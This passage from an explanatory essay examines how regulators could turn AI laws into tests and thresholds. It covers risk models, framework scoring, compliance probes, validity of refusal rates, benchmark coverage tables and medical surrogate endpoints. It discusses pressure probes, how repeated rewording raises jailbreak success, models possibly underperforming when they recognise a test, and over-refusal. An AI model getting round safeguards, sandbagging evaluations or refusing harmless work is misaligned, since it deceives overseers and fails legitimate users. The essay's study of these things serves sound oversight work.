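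A developer then builds a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. It uses this to set thresholds for two kinds of measurable signal. Key risk indicators are proxies for the level of a risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. Key control indicators are proxies for how well a risk is mitigated, such as the share of attacks that get past the AI model's safeguards. The thresholds are paired, so if the AI model reaches a certain capability, the developer must reach a certain level of protection, and must put development on hold if it cannot.

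Campos and colleagues give a fictional cyber example. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, its developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Security levels describe how hard it would be for various kinds of attacker to steal the model.

Such a rule could arise because, once a regulator has fixed a tolerance for risk, a model's capability determines the protection it needs. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that criminals have a 10% chance of stealing the model in a given year, and that a model with this Cybench score would give them a 20% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The yearly risk is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, twice the 1% tolerance. If level 3 security cuts the chance of theft to 4%, the risk falls to 0.8%, and the developer may proceed. If a later model gives thieves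 a 50% chance of causing that damage, the same security leaves a risk of 2%, and the developer would have to cut the chance of theft from 4% to below 2%.

This calculation covers only theft. Criminals might also misuse the model through an ordinary account, so the developer would need a second control indicator for that route, and the combined risk would have to stay within the tolerance.

This approach is attractive mainly because it gives a reason for each threshold. A critic who thinks the rule is too lax can say which probability she disputes. The main difficulty is finding the probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. A developer could ask them, for example, which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They concede that it remains hard to quantify the link between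 capabilities and risks. An inspector could confirm that a developer had reached both thresholds, but the claim that the risk is below 1% would still depend on the experts' guesses.

Developers have mostly not tried to turn legal requirements into tests and thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from SaferAI's framework. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

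Scores were especially low for the numbers that paired indicators require. No developer stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum attack success rate. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining why its safeguards suited its capability thresholds.

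These results have limitations. SaferAI wrote both the framework and the assessment, and it helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than what developers did. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, others can check the absence of numbers fairly easily, and that finding does not depend much on how the scorers weighted their criteria.

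The assessment also describes the case of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, whose draft policy included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final policy, published the following month, omitted the thresholds. The explicit numbers made the change visible, as supporters of translation would predict, but did not prevent it, because xAI had written the thresholds itself and was free to delete them.

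Legal enforcement could give developers another reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A broken promise to keep the attack success rate below 1% is easier to prove than a broken promise to maintain "appropriate" safeguards. Regulators could avoid this problem by setting the numbers themselves or by requiring every developer to set its own.

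### Testing models against a supplied rulebook

The COMPL-AI team translated one law by hand. *BMMS*, a workshop paper by Rhodes and Singer (2026) of the company Confidential Core AI, describes a method that could in principle work for any rulebook.

Software first extracts individual obligations from a document. Three AI models from different companies then decide which of them an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. For each obligation that a majority accepts, the method generates four test prompts, called probes: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case, and an attempt to pressure the assistant into breaking the rule. Another AI model acts as judge, scoring each response 0 for compliance, 0.5 for a marginal case or 1 for a violation. It excludes responses that do not engage with the test.

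The compliance score is 1 minus the weighted average of these marks. Obligations with words like "must" have a weight of 5, and those with words like "should" have a weight of 1.5. If a model breaks a "must" rule on one of four probes and a "should" rule on two of four, its average marks are 0.25 and 0.50, so it scores 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.50) ÷ 6.5, or about 0.69. A second measure, the score for direct requests minus the score under pressure, shows how far compliance drops under pressure.

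Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including laws, financial rules, and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models' behaviour. The panel accepted 68% of the obligations in the companies' specifications, but only 32% of those in laws on AI transparency and 25% of those in financial conduct rules. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that it would accept at least 60% of the obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act, but it accepted 39%. The rate was lower because much of Article 50 covers how providers must design their systems, which no single response from a model can satisfy or violate.

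This is probably the most important result for the translation view, because it suggests that much of the law has no direct equivalent in model behaviour. A regulator can still check whether a provider has met its legal duties, but it would have to examine the provider's design process, records or staff as well as its model.

The method's own validity checks gave mixed results. One human expert reviewed 60 obligations without knowing the panel's decisions. The expert agreed that an accepted item applied to an AI system in 17 of 18 cases from company specifications, but in only 4 of 6 from financial conduct rules and 0 of 2 from transparency laws and acceptable-use policies. These samples are tiny, but they give little reason to trust the method on legislation. The software's wording was faithful to the original text for 53 of the 56 items the expert could check. However, it sometimes left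 out exceptions, so a model that correctly followed an exception could appear to break the rule.

Rhodes and Singer also had two other AI models judge some of the same responses. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge. They had decided that a good measure should vary by less than 0.05, and the compliance score did not meet this standard for most models. This is a problem for a legal pass mark, because a model could pass with one judge and fail with another. A regulator could name an official judge to make the results consistent, but it would still have to show that this judge's scores were correct.

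Models differed widely in how well they followed their own developers' rules. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's "must" rules on 58 of 160 probes, or 36%. Rhodes and Singer's abstract instead gives 70.7%, the share of rules that GPT-4o broke at least once. Both figures are correct, but they could lead a regulator to quite different conclusions. On Anthropic's rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed no violations on 88 probes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed 3 on 87. The main judge was also an Anthropic model, but scores from the other two judges showed the same large gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models.

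The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI released the tested version 16 months before the specification. GPT-5.5, released after the specification, violated OpenAI's rules on 32% of a matched set of probes, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models violated the same rules on 22% and 23%. Because the judge affects how high the scores are, the order of the models is more reliable than any of these percentages.

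### What a harmonised standard would add

Neither COMPL-AI nor BMMS has legal force. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could provide that force. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

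Unlike the compute threshold's presumption, this one favours the provider, because the authority would have to produce the evidence. If a standard contained a test for disclosing AI presence and a pass mark of 0.95, a provider that scored 0.96 could expect regulators to leave it alone on that point. This would give companies the certainty that supporters of translation promise, but it would also make mistakes in the test more serious. A provider could settle for proxy compliance, meeting the visible requirement while doing less to reduce harm than society would want.

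The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on accuracy would give no protection against a complaint about cybersecurity. A standard also does not have to contain any scores. The first AI Act standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management, which mostly concerns a company's procedures.

The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted those for high-risk systems by April 2025, and the standards bodies later aimed for the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the duties that depend on them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments of July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission also published draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

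No harmonised standard appears to be in place as of early October 2026 for the models that Article 55 covers. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance for now, but under the Act only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

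## The view that each score must be validated for the claim it supports

Regulators who settle on a test and a pass mark still have to work out what a pass shows. Measurement theorists, who study how scores relate to properties that nobody can observe directly, argue that a benchmark should be judged valid or invalid only for a particular claim, because the same score can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another.

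The idea comes from psychological testing. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer open-ended questions in the same subjects, unless someone checks that the ability carries over. It is even weaker evidence that the model can reason in general.

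Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied similar ideas to algorithmic fairness. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, credits them with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. Several professional organisations for educational and psychological testing accept that validity depends on the claim a score is used to support, though not all theorists agree.

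Under this view, a benchmark that cannot establish a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so a regulator can accept the score and reject the broad claim.

### What the refusal rate would have to show

The hypothetical developer's model answered 16 of 2,000 weapons-related test prompts, a refusal rate of 99.2%. If users sent it 10 million such requests after release and it failed as often as it did in the test, it would answer 80,000 of them.

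The measured failure rate is also subject to chance. With 16 failures in 2,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.3%, or roughly 50,000 to 130,000 failures in every 10 million answers. This range holds only if the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask.

The count of 16 depends on who marks the replies, and simple agreement between markers can be misleading when failures are rare. If two markers each flag 16 replies but never the same one, they still agree on 1,968 of the 2,000, or 98.4%. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and these two markers would get about 0. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. He picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may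 be lower across the field.

Even if the marks are accurate, the developer needs several other kinds of evidence to support its claim that it has adequately mitigated misuse. Salaudeen and colleagues sort these kinds of evidence into five types of validity.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything relevant to the claim. To establish it, the developer could ask weapons experts to list the types of weapon, the stages of making one and the ways of asking for help, then count the prompts for each. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 prompts concern biological weapons and all 16 failures are among them. The model would then have answered 16% of the biological prompts, and the developer could not claim that it reliably refuses them. Leaving out a whole category of prompts that the model often answers would undermine the developer's overall claim just as much.

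External validity is how far a result holds outside the test conditions. The developer would need to repeat the test in other languages, in long conversations, and on the versions that customers adapt or connect to other software. It would also have to allow for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, an attacker who reworded a request 100 times would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one answer. A sharp drop in the refusal rate under any of these conditions would refute the claim that the model resists misuse in ordinary service, although the original score would still be correct.

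To establish criterion validity, the developer has to compare the score with a separately measured outcome. The comparison is concurrent if the two measurements happen at about the same time. For example, experts could spend a week attacking several models, and the developer could check whether the models with higher refusal rates resist the attacks better. The comparison is predictive if the outcome comes later. The developer could count the dangerous answers in a sample of real conversations after release and check whether models with higher refusal rates gave fewer. If models that scored 99% gave as many dangerous answers as models that scored 95%, regulators would have little reason to use the score. When almost every model scores between 98% and 100%, the scores may vary too little for the developer to learn anything from the comparison.

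Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property it is meant to measure, here the tendency to withhold help from would-be weapon makers. Researchers often check it by seeing whether tests of the same property agree (convergent validity) and tests of different properties agree less (discriminant validity). Refusal tests do rather badly on convergent validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Different refusal benchmarks often ranked them in quite different orders, so a developer could look better or worse than a rival depending on which benchmark it chose.

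The weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because safety may have several dimensions, as Desai and colleagues point out. A model could refuse weapons requests while helping with fraud. But test format also affected how benchmarks ranked models. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to refusal benchmarks with free-text answers. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks that use an AI model as judge from all the others, sharing this feature strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike, but measuring the same concept did not.

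The discriminant check concerns over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the hypothetical test. Desai and colleagues found that models which did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. But both may measure a general reluctance to answer, which refusal benchmarks reward and over-refusal benchmarks penalise. Elsewhere in the paper, they ignore the sign of a correlation when judging whether two tests are distinct, so a strong inverse correlation would count against distinctness. Under either interpretation, the developer would need to show that its model still answers harmless questions about topics such as vaccine production. If it doesn't, the 99.2% may only reflect a general reluctance to answer.

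Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. Suppose regulators require a 99% refusal rate, and developers respond with models that refuse doctors and vaccine researchers while determined attackers still get around the refusals. The requirement would then do more harm than good, even if every measured refusal rate were accurate. To detect this, regulators would have to track both misuse and the effects on legitimate users.

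Salaudeen and colleagues let the depth of evidence needed for each of the five types vary with the claim. They draw on the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argue that a test can be valid for a practical use if it reliably predicts what the decision-maker cares about, even when theorists disagree about which property it measures. A regulator could then use a refusal rate without settling what refusal is, as long as someone had shown that the rate predicts misuse.

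### A review of 445 benchmarks

Developers often rely on benchmarks made by other researchers, so it matters whether those researchers have already done some of this validation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The papers came from an initial set of 46,114, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut the set to 2,189, the AI model GPT-4o mini removed papers that were off the subject, and reviewers chose the 445 after reading the remaining 522. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

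Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. Contested definitions were typical of benchmarks on alignment, which measure properties such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some (12.3%) relied entirely on material that happened to be easy to get for their test questions, and another 27.0% did so in part.

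Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. This is a serious gap when scores are close. If a second model in the refusal example answered 10 of the 2,000 prompts instead of 16, its developer could advertise a refusal rate of 99.5% against the first model's 99.2%, but a difference of six answers could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who design benchmarks:

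- Define the property and say what the definition leaves out.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limits of any questions taken from older tests.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
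- Study the errors that models make.
- Justify the link between the test and the property.

Studying the refusal test's errors would take little work and would probably be the most informative step. The developer has only 16 replies to read, and a weapons expert could judge how dangerous each one is.

The review has its own measurement problems. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale like kappa's, so some of the percentages could shift with different reviewers. The experts also judged only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can measure a property well even if its makers never explained why it does. Because the review covers academic conferences, it misses tests that AI companies do not publish, including many on dangerous capabilities.

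### Which risks the popular benchmarks cover

COMPL-AI's designers started from the law and looked for benchmarks to match it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from popular benchmarks and examines how much of the Code of Practice they cover. It is a study of content validity, testing the claim that a good set of benchmark scores shows that a provider has assessed systemic risk.

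Prandi and colleagues identified the benchmarks that five large developers reported in their public documents. They chose five of these benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. They took 13 capabilities (such as offensive hacking) and nine propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias) from the Code. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability or propensity the question tested.

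| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Pursuing its own goals or seeking power | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
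| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI models | 0 |
| Coordinating badly or conflicting with other AI models | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four main systemic risks. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber attacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure greatly overstates coverage because it includes questions on hallucination and bias, and counts a question twice if it falls into two categories. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

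The reliability of these counts depends on the classifier. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini's labels matched theirs with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Prandi and colleagues call these values "substantial" and "almost perfect", following a scale from 1977. Caban objects that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide compliance. The capability labels would fall short of that threshold, although it applies to a related statistic.

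The sample is also too small to show how well Gemini finds rare topics. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 would probably contain none. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts assigned. Even so, the main result would hold despite large errors. If Gemini had missed nine in ten of the hacking questions, there would still be only about 310 of them, or 0.16% of the total.

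The large counts deserve more suspicion than the small ones. Most of the "hallucination" questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional exam questions. Gemini counted them because it treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but a wrong answer is not necessarily made up.

The study is also weak evidence of how much testing developers do, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside specialists. Their six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio, which their survey of company documents listed and which OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported. The zeros are good evidence that a provider cannot demonstrate control over systemic risk with these popular benchmarks alone, but developers may still be testing for those risks in other ways.

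### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety test can cover the right topic and still measure the wrong property, as when models score higher mainly because they are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offered a simple way to check for this. They took 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. Across 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

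MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with a capability score combined from 12 tests. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. This comparison makes the two measures look slightly closer to capability than they are, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. Some correlation is also expected, because people naturally prefer competent answers. The result still matters because developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

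For a regulator, the importance of a high correlation with capability again depends on the claim. If more capable models make fewer medical mistakes, patients benefit whatever the reason, and the score supports a claim about mistakes. It doesn't support a provider's claim that its safety measures caused the improvement. To test that claim, the regulator could ask for the same model's scores before and after the safety measures. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation proves little by itself. A benchmark that scored models at random, for example, would not correlate with capability.

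The problem persists in newer models. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Their clearest case is BBQ, which supplied about 96% of the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' collection. In a typical BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias score companies report when they release a model.

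*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2026), tries to separate these influences with a statistical model. Psychologists use latent-factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus error specific to each test. Applied to AI, these tend to produce one dominant "ability" that is a stand-in for the AI model's size. Computer scientists instead use scaling laws to predict performance from size. One recent version extracts abilities with principal component analysis, the technique that Ren and colleagues used. Kearns objects that this technique does not account for measurement error.

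His "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches:

B′ = L(w log n) + E

Here n is the number of parameters in an AI model, w describes how strongly each hidden ability grows with size, L describes how much each test depends on each ability, and E is the error. B′ is the test score corrected for guessing. The correction is based on log[(B − c) ÷ (1 − B)], where B is the raw score and c is the chance of guessing correctly. A raw score of 60% gives 0 on questions with five options, but about −1.4 on questions with two options, where guessing alone would earn 50%.

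Kearns fitted the model to results from 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 sets of difficult puzzles. The model fitted the data better than a pure latent-factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that represented size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

Kearns's method is a promising way to test whether a safety score contains information beyond a model's size, but nobody could use it for Article 55 yet. Kearns studied multiple-choice puzzles and did not include any safety tests. His method also needs results from many models with known parameter counts, but there are few frontier models and their developers often keep the counts secret. Even a perfect separation of abilities would not show that a refusal score is related to real attacks.

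### Whether validation would stall oversight

One objection to requiring validation is that regulators can't wait for it. Developers release new models every few months, and a study of whether refusal rates predict misuse could take years. If a regulator accepted only validated scores, it would have to either let providers keep selling models while experts debated the evidence or block every release.

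*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) gives the most developed reply. It grew out of workshops organised by the European AI Office, where both lead authors work, though they write in a personal capacity. It starts from a principle of EU law that a public measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be equally informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

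To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences between models, specific to the risk, and rigorous, which includes being valid and reliable. An evaluation can meet these criteria to different degrees, so a regulator can demand more evidence for a more important decision.

Mougan and colleagues propose starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when the earlier results make them necessary. They give the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, evaluators show the model the pieces of code where they have planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, so the regulator can stop there. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such hints, so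 the regulator would then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and probably costs the most.

This view works well for dangerous capabilities, because at the first stage the regulator needs to validate only the narrow claim that models which fail the easy task will also fail the hard one. That is far easier than validating an estimate of total risk. However, the claim depends on the model having tried its best, which evaluators cannot assume if the model recognises the test.

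The reply works much less well for safeguards, because there the easy test is informative in the opposite direction. It can quickly show that safeguards are bad, but not that they are good. A model that answers blunt requests for weapons instructions has failed, and no harder test is needed. But a model that refuses 99.2% of blunt requests may still comply with clever ones, so a provider that wants credit for its mitigations still needs evidence from more demanding tests.

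Mougan and colleagues also list as unsolved research problems how much information an evaluation must provide and how to tell whether two evaluations are equally informative. They compare the three hacking tests by argument, without measured costs, and accept that balancing the considerations is partly a value judgement. For now, a regulator can use the principle to identify what to weigh, but not to decide how much each consideration should count.

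Some kinds of validation also take less time and computing than the objection implies. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, or about 44 days on one chip, to compare 56 benchmarks across 53 models. They have published the results, so the designer of a new refusal benchmark could run it on some of the same models and see within days whether it agrees with existing ones. Regulators could reasonably ask for this check before they rely on a benchmark. Comparing benchmarks cannot replace evidence about how a model's safeguards hold up against real attackers, which takes much longer to collect.

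## The view that a proxy must be shown to predict the outcome

Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, early beats. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them on that basis. It used the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. A trial later found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate among heart attack survivors who had these extra beats.

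Medicine has since developed a demanding standard for such substitutions, which requires evidence that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. It is not enough that the surrogate measures something real, or that patients with better readings live longer. If AI regulators adopted this standard, they would accept a higher refusal rate as evidence of lower risk only if earlier changes that raised refusal rates had also reduced misuse.

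### What happened in the arrhythmia trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and their hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The investigators published their first results in *Preliminary report* (1989). By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and tried them on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo.

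Every patient in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate. These were the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrests that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators then tested moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped early because of excess deaths (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

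*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article in a cardiology journal, notes that earlier data on the two drugs, covering more than 3,000 patients, had given no indication of this effect. Many people with heart disease die of it, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell a death caused by the drug from one caused by the disease.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

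To make this definition usable, Prentice requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate readings, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's chances. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate and T is the treatment. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

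In the arrhythmia trial, this would mean that two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats faced the same risk of death, whether they took a drug or the placebo. The patients on the drugs died more often, even though the drugs had suppressed their extra beats. The most likely explanation is that the drugs also did harm in some way that counting extra beats could not detect, although the investigators could not say how.

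A refusal rate would meet the criterion only if two versions of a model with the same rate led to the same amount of misuse, however the developer had achieved that rate. This condition is hard to meet. One developer might train its model to recognise dangerous intentions, while another trains its model to react to a list of alarming words. Both models could refuse 99% of the test prompts, but attackers could get around the second by avoiding the listed words.

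Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, evidence that refusal rates predict misuse when developers change a model's training would not show that they predict it when developers add a filter.

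Evidence that a surrogate has failed in one setting also does not necessarily apply to others. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines overgeneralised the arrhythmia trial's warning by applying it to related drugs and other forms of heart disease without relevant data.

The criterion is also hard to verify. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once they account for the surrogate, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. Statisticians later tried to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate. The estimate can exceed 100%, so it is not a true proportion. In a study of ovarian cancer, it was 134%.

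### The surrogate paradox

Even if a drug improves a surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, the drug may not help patients, because these averages can be taken over different kinds of patient. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for a heart drug, which are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 patients.

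Suppose that 300 of the patients have a condition in which a regular heartbeat is vital. With one, 98% survive, and without one, none do. The other 700 hardly depend on it, and their survival rates are 99% and 98%. Doctors cannot tell the two groups apart. The drug slightly harms the heartbeats of the vulnerable patients and greatly improves those of the others:

| | 300 vulnerable patients | 700 other patients | All 1,000 |
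|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with a regular heartbeat, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by an average of 30 percentage points across all the patients. But 49 more patients die with the drug than without it, because it makes the heartbeat irregular in the patients whose survival most depends on a regular one.

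In this example, the drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, so the paradox can occur without a hidden side effect. Yin and colleagues show that researchers can rule out the paradox if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome is large enough. The threshold depends on the data. Here it is 37 percentage points and the actual effect is 30, so a researcher who applied the test would have known not to rely on the heartbeat.

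AI safeguards could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer retrains its model to refuse more weapons requests, and the refusal rate rises from 90% to 99%. If most of the newly refused requests are blunt ones from people who could never build a weapon, the retraining prevents little harm. If it also makes the model slightly more willing to help people who pose as researchers, the few capable attackers may get more help than before.

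### Evidence from many trials

A single trial cannot show whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, because it supplies only one pair of effects. If a drug slows tumour growth by 20% and extends life by 10%, that result does not show whether the next drug will have the same two-to-one ratio. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore proposed combining many trials and measuring how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome.

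This property is called trial-level surrogacy. Researchers usually measure it with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. At trial level, R² is 1 if the effects on the surrogate perfectly predict the effects on the outcome, and 0 if they do not predict them at all. Buyse and colleagues also calculate R² at the level of individual patients, to show whether patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes.

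They tried the method on two diseases. For advanced ovarian cancer, they had four trials with 1,194 patients. That was too few trials for the calculation, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre, which gave 50 units overall. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. R² was 0.94 at trial level and 0.89 for individual patients, and they concluded that time to progression was an acceptable surrogate. The time gained by using it was modest, since most patients died within a year of progression.

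The figure of 0.94 may be somewhat too high. Some centres had as few as two patients, and both effects were estimated from the same patients. If the patients who received one treatment happened to be healthier, that treatment would look better on both measures.

The other disease was age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys eyesight. The surrogate was the change in a patient's vision after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. Across 36 centres, R² was 0.69 at trial level and 0.48 for individual patients, which Buyse and colleagues considered too low. This suggests that intuition is an unreliable way to choose proxies, because the same eye test taken six months earlier would seem an obvious choice.

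### Applying the standard to AI evaluations

Companies that run AI products have to make similar predictions. A company that changes the instructions given to its customer-service chatbot can quickly score the new version on a fixed set of tasks. To find out whether customers are better off, it needs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. Schultzberg (2026), a researcher at Spotify, asks in the preprint *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* when the company can safely skip the A/B test. He treats each product change as a clinical trial and the evaluation score as the surrogate.

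Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which an evaluation can be valid. The examples here apply them to refusal rates:
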